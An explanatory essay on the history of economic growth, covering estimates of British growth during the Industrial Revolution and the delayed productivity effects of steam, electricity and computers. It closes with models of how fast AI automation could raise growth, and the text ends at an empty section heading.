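Broadberry and van Leeuwen built a new yearly series from farm accounts, iron output, building, trade and many other records. It broadly confirms the slower growth that Crafts and Harley found. Industrial growth rose between about 1740 and 1840, then slowed. The two sets of estimates differ more on farming. Crafts and Harley had suggested a marked slowdown in the third quarter of the eighteenth century, which Broadberry and van Leeuwen do not find.

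### Was it a jump?

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later extended the yearly series back to 1270. Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted trends to it in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*. Using straight lines on a logarithmic scale, they estimated that total output grew by 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781 and by 2.04% a year from 1781 to 1913. A curve fitted the later period better. Its coefficients imply that growth was about 1.4% a year just after 1781, peaked at 2.27% in 1857 and then declined.

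At 0.60% a year, output doubles in about 117 years. The climb to the peak took 76 years, about two-thirds of that doubling time, so by that measure it was not a jump. It was also far more gradual than the farming transition in Hanson's fit. Nearly half of the rise comes at once in 1781, but the sharpness of that step depends on the method, and a trend that smooths the data rises without any step.

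Income per person gives a different answer. Apart from a one-time gain after the Black Death, Crafts and Mills find the following trends.

| Period | Yearly growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% |

At 0.03% a year, income per person would take about 2,300 years to double. The change from 1663 to 1822 took 7% of that time, so it would count as a jump, even with the slowdown in the middle. But the early growth rate is hard to distinguish from zero. If it was zero, the doubling time was infinite, and any lasting rise, however slow, would count as a jump. The yardstick is therefore more informative about total output, which was already growing.

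Estimates for the centuries before 1800 still conflict. In the Broadberry series, the Black Death raised output per person by 36% and the gain lasted. In the wage data, daily pay rose after the plague, but the gain had disappeared by the early seventeenth century. Gregory Clark, who compiled those wage data, estimated that incomes around the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than they had been 400 years earlier.

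Changes in working time may explain part of the conflict. According to one set of estimates that Bouscasse and colleagues use, people worked far fewer days after the Black Death, returned to the old level by the early seventeenth century, and then worked more than ever. If so, yearly income rose less than daily wages after the plague and later fell less. But historians disagree about how much the number of working days changed.

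Estimates of productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution itself are easier to reconcile. Crafts finds growth of 0.19% a year for 1801–1830, and Bouscasse and colleagues find about 0.5% a year for 1810–1860. The second period includes more of the middle of the century, when Crafts also finds faster growth. In addition, Crafts counts only labour and capital as inputs, which overstates input growth and so understates productivity growth when the amount of land is fixed.

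### A technology waiting until it pays

Growth can change direction even if technology improves smoothly throughout. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, show this with an economy that can make the same good in two ways:

farm output = A × capital^0.1 × labour^0.6 × land^0.3

factory output = B × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

A and B are the levels of technology. The key difference is that factories need no land. A grows by about 0.09% a year and B by about 1.2%.

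At first, B is too low for a factory to earn enough to pay its workers and the owners of its capital, so nobody builds one. Better farming only increases the population, while wages and the cost of capital stay the same. But B keeps rising until a factory can cover its costs, and workers and capital start moving into factories. In this model, industrialisation is certain to happen eventually, as long as B improves at all.

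*On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2023) uses an easily worked version without capital. Suppose one more farm worker adds 100 units of output, and this figure stays constant because population growth offsets improvements in farming. A factory worker could make 50 units at first, rising by 1% a year. Nobody works in a factory for 70 years, until factory work pays as well as farm work and people begin to move. If land's weight in farming is 0.5, the economy develops as follows.

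| Years after the first factory | Workers on farms | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 35 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 70 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 105 | 12% | 0.8% |
| 140 | 6% | 0.9% |

Although the factories appear suddenly, growth climbs gradually from its old rate towards 1% as the factories' share rises. Under these assumptions, the share of workers on farms falls by 2% a year, which is the growth rate of factory technology (1%) divided by land's weight (0.5).

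The English record supports part of this story. Hansen and Prescott cite figures for British output per hour, in 1985 dollars, of 0.82 in 1700, 0.84 in 1780, 1.21 in 1820 and 2.15 in 1870. These figures and the falling importance of land both fit a switch around 1800.

The model's timing fits the British data less well. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, less than 1% of workers and capital remain in the land-using technology after three generations, or about a century. According to Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, the share of British workers in farming has fallen by about 2.1% a year since the Second World War. At that rate, about a tenth of workers would still be on farms a century after the switch, and the share would take more than two centuries to fall to 1%.

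The simulation is too fast mainly because Hansen and Prescott gave land a weight of 0.3 and set long-run growth of income per person at 2% a year, as in rich countries after 1945. In the simpler model, those values would make the farm share fall by almost 7% a year. It would fall by 1.9% a year with growth of 1%, which is closer to nineteenth-century Britain's, and a land weight of 0.54, which Bouscasse and colleagues estimate. The speed of such a switch therefore depends on how much the old technology relied on land.

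Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke also used the decline in farm work to date the start of the transition. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the farm share of employment since 1949 and extended it backwards until it reached 100%, which for Britain was in 1812. British growth was higher and rising after that date. But the farm share cannot have been 100% in 1812, when Britain already had cotton mills, coal mines and a capital city of about a million people. Bouscasse and colleagues cite research that dates the movement of English workers out of farming from about 1600. The line summarises the later decline well, but 1812 is not literally when workers began to leave the land.

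The assumption of smooth progress has two further problems. First, English productivity seems to have stood still before 1600 and then started to grow, two centuries before the supposed switch. A model in which each technology always improves at a constant rate cannot account for this. Second, the model explains why fast progress in one technology might go unnoticed for a long time, but it assumes the fast progress. It does not explain how factory technology could improve thirteen times as fast as farming while nobody ran a factory. People must have learned by running mines, mills and workshops on a small scale.

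### What farms and factories did for each other

Industry competed with farming but also needed it to feed workers, whereas the two technologies in Hansen and Prescott's model only compete. Farmers therefore had to produce more food per worker before many people could leave the land. Bouscasse and colleagues cite an estimate that farm productivity in 1850 was 2.6 times its level in 1500. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, although imports provided some of the food.

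Broadberry and van Leeuwen find rising yields for all the main grains after 1700, especially wheat and oats, and a very large increase in potatoes. Meat, milk and other animal products grew even faster and made up nearly 60% of farm output by the late nineteenth century. Farmers also supplied industry with wool and hides, and fed the horses that moved its goods. Each horse ate about 2.4 tons of hay a year, so early industry also depended on land for transport.

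Industry was slow to benefit farming in return. Its earliest large contribution was probably coal, which reduced the use of firewood by 90% between 1700 and 1850 and freed woodland for other uses. Machines had not yet replaced draught animals, which supplied almost 50% more energy in 1850 than in 1800. Tractors and cheap artificial nitrogen fertiliser became common only in the twentieth century, when they allowed a small number of farmers to feed everyone else.

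This exchange supports Hanson's view of industry and farming as complements, which he used to explain the low CES power of 0.094. It also helps explain why growth was slow early on. Factories needed food, fodder and workers that only farms could provide, so they could not grow much faster than that supply. This limit weakened as coal, imports and later farm machinery became available.

### One tipping point or many causes?

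Some explanations of the Industrial Revolution imply a threshold beyond which growth leads to more growth. The economic historian Robert Allen stresses that British wages were high and coal was cheap. Suppose a machine costs £10 a year to run, including its fuel, and replaces one worker. It saves money where a worker earns £12 a year and loses money where a worker earns £8. Inventors therefore had a reason to develop spinning machines and steam engines in Britain but not elsewhere. Once such machines are in use, people can improve them until they save money in low-wage countries too.

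Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, emphasises ideas. He argues that growth began when educated Europeans came to believe that they could improve human life through science and reason, and built up useful knowledge, meaning knowledge of nature that people can apply in production. People can improve a technique more easily if they understand why it works, so one invention is more likely to lead to another. Wrigley emphasises energy. He argues that land limits an economy that gets its heat and power from plants and animals, and that coal removed this limit.

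None of these explanations fits the English dates perfectly. Allen's theory attributes high wages in the eighteenth century to growth in the seventeenth, so it explains how growth continued better than how it began. The beliefs that Mokyr describes spread at about the right time, but it is hard to say exactly when they should have raised growth. Coal use grew twelvefold between 1560 and 1700, long before output growth peaked.

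The dates count against the popular explanation that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 started growth by making property secure. In the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680. It grew by 4.2% a decade in the forty years before 1680 and by 4.5% afterwards, so there was no sharp change. Better candidates for what started growth include cheap printed books and wider literacy, Henry VIII's seizure and sale of monastery land, and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade.

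Printing, trade, secure property, coal and science developed at different times, so by Christiano's argument they would have raised growth gradually. Another participant in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* objected that some of these causes may have had much larger effects than others. Most inventions bring a burst of progress that fades, but if a few bursts are far larger than the rest, they will largely determine the overall pattern of growth.

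If growth needed all of its causes at once, as an engine needs fuel, air and a spark, it would not have started until the last one was in place, and could then have jumped. The English evidence favours a gradual rise. Productivity began to grow before most of the supposed causes were in place, and output growth increased again as coal and machines spread. Coal may have been one of the few very large causes, but it took centuries to replace other sources of energy.

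### Latecomers

World growth sped up even more gradually than British growth, because Britain was small. England had about 1% of the world's people in 1740. If Britain produced 3% of world output, raising its growth rate by 1.7 percentage points would have added only about 0.05 points to world growth.

Other countries followed at very different times. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, using the method that gave 1812 for Britain, date the start of the transition to 1851 in Sweden, 1874 in Japan, 1875 in the United States, 1965 in India and 1977 in China. The dates are rough. For example, the method gives 1889 for France, which they think may be decades too late, and 1908 for Germany, which by then was already one of the world's leading industrial powers. But the gap between the first countries and the last was certainly well over a century.

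Such gaps can make even very sudden changes look gradual in world growth. If ten countries of equal size each grew by 0.2% a year, and every 20 years one of them switched overnight to 2%, world growth would take about 120 years to get 90% of the way to the new rate. That is a third of the old doubling time of 350 years. The staggered spread of industry may therefore explain part of the slow transition in Hanson's fit, but not all of it, since growth also rose slowly within Britain.

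Some latecomers grew far faster than Britain ever had. Japan's output grew by roughly 9% a year from the mid-1950s to 1973, increasing almost fivefold in 18 years. South Korea's grew by an average of about 8% a year for three decades from the early 1960s, increasing about tenfold. British output grew by only 3.4% a year between 1950 and 1973, the period when, according to Crafts, British productivity grew fastest.

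Latecomers could grow so fast because they did not have to invent everything they used. They could buy machines, license designs, send students abroad and copy methods that had taken richer countries generations to develop. They could also sell to large existing markets abroad. A country that goes from a tenth of the leader's income per person to half of it in 40 years must grow about 4 percentage points a year faster than the leader, or about 6% a year if the leader grows by 2%.

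This extra growth ends as the gap closes. Japan's growth fell sharply after 1973, and South Korea's also slowed as it became rich. Relative to the leading countries, catching up is a jump in level, though it can last for decades and look like a jump in growth. World growth includes this temporary boost, so it can exceed growth at the frontier (the countries that already use the best available technology).

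Japan and South Korea built factories, trained workers and moved people out of farming quickly enough to grow by 8% or 9% a year for decades. The difficulty of these tasks alone therefore doesn't explain why the leading countries grew by only 2% or 3%. But neither Japan nor South Korea had to discover new technology at that speed, so their growth isn't evidence of how fast the technological frontier can move. If AI made discovery much faster, the leading economies might be able to put the results to use about as fast as Japan and South Korea did. Growth above 30% a year would require them to do so several times faster.

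## Steam, electricity and computers

When a technology is new to the whole world, people first have to learn how to use it well, because they can't copy a leading country as Japan and South Korea did. Economists have studied this most closely for steam power, electricity and computers. They call these general-purpose technologies because people use them across most of the economy, keep improving them and base further inventions on them. Each had its largest effect on growth decades after its invention, because other things had to change first.

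### Steam after Watt

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. The calculation has two parts. More steam power per worker raises output in proportion to the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam engines, and cheaper steam power frees resources for other uses.

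Between 1870 and 1910, for example, income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. This growth in horsepower added 0.022 × 3.9 = 0.09 percentage points a year to economic growth. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, which saved £38 million a year on the 9.7 million horsepower in use. That was 1.8% of national output, and spread over forty years it added another 0.05 points to yearly growth. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways, which at first ran entirely on steam.

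| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that steam accounted for at most a twentieth of the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1830. Its contribution peaked after 1850, at about a third.

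The effect came so late mainly because early engines ran at low pressure and wasted coal. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in the engines before Watt's took 12.5 pounds in his, 5 in a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 in the best engines of the early twentieth century. High pressure required better boilers. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, used high-pressure engines from the early nineteenth century, but textile mills could not run them profitably until a new boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The theory of heat did not explain why high pressure saved so much fuel until around 1850, and engineers then put far more effort into developing high-pressure engines.

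Until then, water wheels competed well with steam engines. In 1830 steam and water each supplied 160,000 horsepower in Britain. By 1870 steam supplied nine times as much as water. But mines and cotton mills used almost half of that steam power, and farms used hardly any.

These estimates leave out indirect benefits. Before 1850 these were probably small, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Later, better engines helped factories grow and cluster together, and steamships made trade cheaper. Including these effects would raise the estimates of steam's contribution, mostly after 1850. The estimates also don't measure how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else.

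Steam contributed little to growth before 1830, but coal may still have done much to free Britain from its dependence on land, because people also burned coal for heat.

### One large motor

The first commercial central power station in the United States opened in New York on 4 September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Factories probably began to drive machines with electricity in 1883. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the power capacity that drove American factory machinery.

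The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990, in a short paper comparing the computer with the dynamo, an early electric generator. An observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used accounts by engineers and factory owners to explain why.

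In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected these shafts to shorter ones, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

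At first, factory owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. They gained little because the motor did the same job as the engine and power was already a small expense. Devine estimates that driving the machinery accounted for about 5% of production costs. Even free power would therefore have cut costs by only about 5%. The formula for complements puts a similar cap on the gain from a fast-improving part that starts with a 5% share.

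Some factories then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could switch off one department while another kept working, which typically cut their coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up at most 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. The freedom to arrange departments differently was probably worth at least as much.

### A motor for every machine

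The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts altogether. Workers could then arrange the machines in the order they used them, so materials travelled shorter distances. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and better lighting. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a factory could expand without rebuilding its shafts. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

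In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20% to 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Such reports came from enthusiasts and early adopters, so the average gain was probably smaller. But it could easily exceed the 5% that factories would have saved if power had been free, because electricity now changed how the rest of the factory worked.

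Separate motors did not become the usual arrangement until the 1920s. They required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and toolmakers had to redesign machines they had made for belts. Many small factories could not afford a generator and had to wait for power companies to supply them. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

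Owners were also reluctant to scrap equipment that still worked, and new factories switched more readily than old ones. One shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its shafts in 1962. Managers needed help because separate motors did not automatically raise productivity. In 1905 Detroit's power company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work for free.

Electric motors supplied 25% of the power capacity for factory machinery in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. According to Devine, output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year in the three decades before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards, including 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by 50% in the 1920s.

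The timing fits the S-curve that new methods usually follow as they spread. If each switch brings a one-time gain, productivity grows fastest when about half of all users have switched. Electric motors reached that point around the end of the First World War. David also found a strong link between the growth of separate motors and the productivity surge of the 1920s. But factories adopted other new methods, such as the assembly line, in the same decade, so some of the surge had other causes.

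### The Solow paradox

Businesses began to buy computers in the 1950s. The microprocessor, which made small computers possible, appeared in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. His observation became known as the Solow paradox.

Part of the answer is that computers still provided only a small share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment: less than 1% in 1979, about 5% in 1985 and 14% in 1990. By this measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories soon after 1900.

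Businesses also had to learn how to use computers. Training, support and upkeep could bring the cost of owning a personal computer to ten times its purchase price. Many companies added personal computers but kept their large central machines and their old ways of working, much as the first electric factories kept their drive shafts.

Crafts thinks the paradox is less puzzling than it seems, because computers were already adding more to growth than steam ever had. The table shows the estimates he used for the comparison, which the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel made for American businesses outside farming.

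| Contribution to yearly growth of output per hour | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, software and telecoms equipment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total (% a year) | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computers contributed 0.68 points before 1990, nearly twice steam's peak of 0.38. American statisticians adjust computer prices for rising quality, and Crafts had no equivalent adjustment for steam engines, but this explains only about 0.2 points of the difference. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) also applied the same method to electricity and again concluded that computers already contributed a relatively large amount before 1995.

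Everything else contributed about the same amount to growth in all three periods, so by this accounting computers explain the whole rise in growth in the late 1990s. A large part of that rise came from the computer industry itself, which was learning to make much better machines at lower cost.

The surge did not last. Output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004, but by only about 1.3% a year from then until 2016. Ten years of growth 1.4 points above the earlier rate would leave output per hour about 15% higher. So far, the computer surge looks more like a one-time rise in output per hour than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

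### Investment that the accounts miss

Productivity statistics can also be misleading while businesses are adapting to a new technology. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It buys new software and moves five workers from production to redesigning how everyone works. Output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5%. But the five workers have produced something valuable, a better way of working, which statisticians mostly don't count as output.

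Once the redesign is complete, all 100 workers are back in production and make 110 units. Measured productivity is now 16% above its low point. That rise overstates the gain, because some of the extra output is a return on the earlier investment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, tracing a J on a graph.

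They estimate the hidden investment from share prices. Investors value companies with many computers at far more than their buildings and equipment would cost, which suggests that these companies own other assets, such as trained staff and better methods. Counting these assets raises their estimate of American productivity in 2017 to about 16% above the official figure. But share prices also reflect market power and hopes for future profits, so this method could overstate the hidden assets.

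The J-curve explains a temporary dip better than decades of slow growth. If the company in the example always kept five workers on redesign, its measured output would always be 5% too low, but its measured growth rate would be about right. Hidden investment reduces measured growth only while it is becoming a larger part of the economy. If the 16% gap built up over thirty years, correcting for it would add about half a percentage point to yearly growth, which is considerable but far too small to count as a jump.

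### Two centuries at 1.7%

American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman's figures, doubling about every 41 years. None of the three technologies permanently raised that growth rate. Growth in total output probably slowed, because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

Economists can interpret this steadiness in two ways. New technologies may arrive fairly regularly, each only replacing the fading gains of the last, so that no single one matters much for long-run growth. Or each one may have prevented a slowdown, and growth would have fallen without it. Both interpretations fit the growth figures, but they differ on what people would have done if, say, nobody had developed electric power.

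Steam was still spreading when electricity arrived. Crafts finds that the growing use of steam engines added 0.04 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in British industry in 1800–1830, 0.11 in 1830–1870 and 0.20 in 1870–1910. Railways did contribute less after 1870. But the figures for steam engines do not fit very well with some economists' argument that growth slowed in the late nineteenth century because the gains from steam were running out before electricity was ready.

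The figures for computers seem to favour the second reading, since growth in the late 1990s would have been only 0.64% a year without their contribution. But if computers had not existed, engineers and investors would have worked on other things. The surge also only returned growth in output per hour to about its rate in the 1950s and 1960s, so computers may have made up for shrinking gains from earlier technologies.

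Roodman suggests that steady growth may be temporary, either a century-long pause in a longer acceleration or the start of a slowdown. At 1.7% a year, income per person doubles fewer than five times in two centuries, which is little evidence that steady growth is permanent.

### Equal steps

Productivity may have grown less steadily than income. Jones and colleagues argue that productivity rises by the same amount each year, and find that this describes the United States well since about 1930. If productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year, so its annual growth rate fell from 2.5% to 1.25% over forty years.

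They fitted growth in equal steps and growth by equal percentages to data from 1947–1983, then projected each to 2019. The equal-percentage forecast was much too high, while the equal-step forecast came close. In a more formal test on data from 1890 onwards, they initially gave equal steps only a 10% chance of being the better description, and the evidence raised this to nearly 100%. Equal steps also gave better ten-year forecasts in 22 of 23 countries.

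If they are right, economists should have expected percentage growth to decline after the 1970s, and the decline does not show that computers failed. New technologies may be necessary just to keep the absolute gains the same size.

The steps cannot always have been this large, because subtracting 0.025 a year from the 1947 level would put American productivity at zero in 1907. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), an earlier version of the research, finds that the steps grew larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The growth rates in the table follow from Philippon's figures, which use Britain as the leading economy before 1930 and the United States afterwards.

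| Period | Yearly step (productivity in 1930 = 1) | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

In this account, growth jumps three times and declines slowly after each jump. The first break, in 1650, came before steam, electricity and computers, though it roughly fits the evidence from English wages that productivity began to rise in the seventeenth century. The second came in 1830, when the railway from Liverpool to Manchester opened and steam caught up with water power, but steam was still adding little to growth. Philippon links the third, in 1930, to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, and finds no break from computers.

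The size of the last break is doubtful because Philippon switches from British to American data in the year it occurs. A test on American data alone also finds a break, in 1933. But in Jones and colleagues' estimates for the United States, the yearly step became only about 3.5 times as large between the 1930s and 1950, compared with nine times in Philippon's combined series. In addition, the figures before 1930 are based on income per person, so they count longer working hours as higher productivity.

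American income growth could stay near its average even when productivity growth changed abruptly, because income also depends on how much people invest. Before 1919, manufacturers used more and more capital for each unit they produced. After that, they produced more with each unit of capital.

### Did the delays get shorter?

If each technology took less time than the last to affect growth, AI might take even less. Whether each one did depends partly on when we start counting.

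| Technology | Starting point | Largest measured effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | 80–100 years |
| Electricity | First US central power station, 1882 | 1920s | about 40 years |
| Computers | First commercial computers, about 1951 | 1995–2004 | 45–55 years |
| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | 25–35 years |

The text of Crafts's working paper gives a delay of about 80 years for steam, and the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), gives about a hundred. On either figure, the delay for electricity was at most half as long. Crafts attributes steam's long delay partly to the primitive science of the time. It is less clear that the delay was shorter again for computers, because the result changes completely if we start counting from the microprocessor.

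Early adoption does not settle the question either. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of the power capacity for factory machinery. Computers took about 18 years to make the same climb as a share of equipment services, although the final years are projected. But the computer figures are adjusted for improvements in quality, while the motor figures count only horsepower. Motors that drove individual machines or groups of machines increased their share by 26% a year between 1899 and 1914, the same rate as computers between 1979 and 1997.

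### Could AI do the reorganising?

People had to work out for themselves how to redesign factories for electric motors. Roodman thinks people might build machines that are better than the human brain at making and carrying out plans in complex situations. Such machines could do some of the work that delayed the earlier technologies, such as redesigning a company's procedures, writing its software and training its staff.

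The history of electricity suggests that this would remove only part of the delay. Engineers were already discussing the advantages of separate motors in 1895, and by 1901 they had reports of large gains in output, but most factories took another twenty years or more to switch. Their owners were waiting for cheaper power, suitable machine tools and the end of their old equipment's useful life. Even a perfect factory plan in 1901 would not have removed these obstacles.

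Better planning could have helped indirectly, for example by speeding up the design of new machine tools. It would have helped steam more, because engineers spent decades learning to build good boilers and understand high pressure. So how much AI shortens the delay depends on whether businesses lack knowledge or physical equipment.

Electricity is probably a better guide to AI's effect on factories, farms and construction than on office work. A company can change its software without replacing a building, and AI can use existing computers and networks. New companies could also organise their work around AI from the start, as new factories did with electricity, but they would still depend on customers, suppliers and regulators who may change more slowly.

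## How fast could AI raise growth?

Forecasts of AI-driven growth range from an extra half a percentage point a year by 2075 to output that doubles in weeks. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much AI will do without people, and how much the work that still needs people would limit growth.

### When the automated part gets large

In the discussion of Garfinkel's study, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that needs hardly any human labour and doubles in size every one to two years. When it reaches 10% of output, it would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth. One to two years later, it would add about 10 percentage points.

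Suppose total output is a plain sum, the automated part doubles every 18 months and everything else grows by 3% a year.

| Automated part's share of output | Growth of total output | Years since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | – |
| 10% | 7% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 5.1 |
| 90% | 42% | 5.1 |

These are continuously compounded growth rates at the moment when the automated part reaches each share of output. In the year after it reaches half, total output would rise by 31%, just above the usual 30% threshold for what writers on AI call explosive growth.

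The automated part takes about ten years to go from 10% to 90% of output, or 43% of the old 23-year doubling time. Relative to doubling time, the AI transition would be about as gradual as the industrial transition in Hanson's fit and far less abrupt than the farming one, even though growth would rise about sevenfold in eleven years.

### The seven-month threshold

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. The takeoff in the example above is slow by this test. Output first doubles within four years when the automated part reaches about 53% of the total, and it never doubles in one year because even the automated part takes more than a year to double.

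We can work out how fast the automated part would have to grow for takeoff to be fast. Assume again a plain sum with the rest growing 3% a year, and assume that the automated part grows by a constant factor m each year. Take the start of the first year in which total output doubles, set the rest of the economy at 1 and call the automated part r. Because output doubles during that year,

1.03 + m × r = 2 × (1 + r), so r = 0.97 / (m − 2).

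Four years earlier, the rest of the economy was 0.888 and the automated part was r / m^4. Takeoff is therefore slow if

1 + r ≥ 2 × (0.888 + r / m^4).

The two sides are equal when m is about 3.2, a doubling every 7.1 months. At that speed, the automated part grows from less than 1% to 44% of output in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. If the automated part doubled every nine months instead, output would triple over those four years, so takeoff would clearly be slow. If it doubled every six months, output would rise by only 67%, and takeoff would be fast.

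The threshold depends moderately on the assumptions. If the rest of the economy did not grow, the threshold would be 7.6 months. If the two parts were complements with a CES power of 0.5, it would be 4.4 months, because the automated part would need to grow much faster to double the total in one year. Christiano cites this complementarity as one reason to think a fast takeoff is unlikely.

The assumption of a constant doubling time matters more. If AI speeds up its own development, an automated part that doubles every 18 months while it is small could double every few months once it is large. Takeoff could then be fast even though someone extrapolating from the early figures would have expected a slow one.

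### When the economy can produce its own labour

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why AI might make growth jump when steam and computers did not. Until about 1880, he argues, growth sped up in the way Kremer described, because more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. Then people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. On his account, this is why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year since 1900.

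AI that could do nearly all work, including research, would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Without such AI, Davidson thinks growth could well slow, because each improvement in technology takes more research than the last and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth declines.

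Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show when such a loop speeds up and when it fades. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is technology, K is the stock of machines, including AI systems, and β is how strongly output responds to more machines. From American data, they take an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%.

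Suppose machines can't replace people, the number of people is fixed and β is 0.4, roughly capital's share of income today. Doubling both machines and research then raises output by a factor of 2^(0.4 + 0.32), or 1.65. Because output has less than doubled, it can't support another doubling at the same pace, and growth fades. If machines can do everything people do and β is 1, the same doubling raises output 2.5-fold. That supports an even larger expansion next time, so growth accelerates.

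The two exponents add up to 1 when β is 0.68, which is the threshold for accelerating growth. Growth could accelerate even if inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land, had a combined weight of, say, a quarter.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year with no new technology at all, if AI workers were cheap enough. In this version, the economy invests a fraction s of its output in machines and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% if an AI system that does one person's work costs no more than

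$150,000 × s^(10/7).

Matching the human brain's computation is estimated to cost about $15,000, based on the price of computing power and a rough figure for how much computation the brain performs. At that price, the economy would have to invest 20% of its output, which is normal for Western countries. At $50,000, it would have to invest 46%.

The calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that equipment loses far less than 30% of its value each year. The second assumption is doubtful for computer chips. If all the equipment lost 20% of its value each year, the required investment would rise from 20% to 33% of output. That is high but not impossible, since some East Asian countries have saved far more than Western ones.

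Hanson built an earlier model of this kind in 2001. In it, expensive AI first does only the jobs where it has the greatest advantage over people, then takes over most of the others as computers get cheaper. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth then rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving. At 40%, output doubles about every two years. Hanson's extrapolation from past growth modes gave a doubling every two weeks, about fifty times as fast. The slower forecast is useful because it follows from a stated mechanism, although Hanson chose cautious values for it.

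These models assume that AI can replace people in almost all work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask how much automation is enough. In their model, a discovery in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they restate this condition as a requirement that every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually return more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends partly on labour's share of the economy today and on how quickly research in AI software and computer hardware runs into diminishing returns.

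In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years. As in Roodman's model, infinite output means only that the model no longer works at that point. The researchers add that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the result depends heavily on the pace of automation.

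Even the more cautious forecasters in this camp give explosive growth a substantial chance. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that Davidson tentatively gave it a 30% chance, if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They examined nine objections and took regulation especially seriously. But they think governments would need to coordinate worldwide for a long time to hold growth down, even as AI became cheaper to train and more rewarding to use.

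### The tasks that remain

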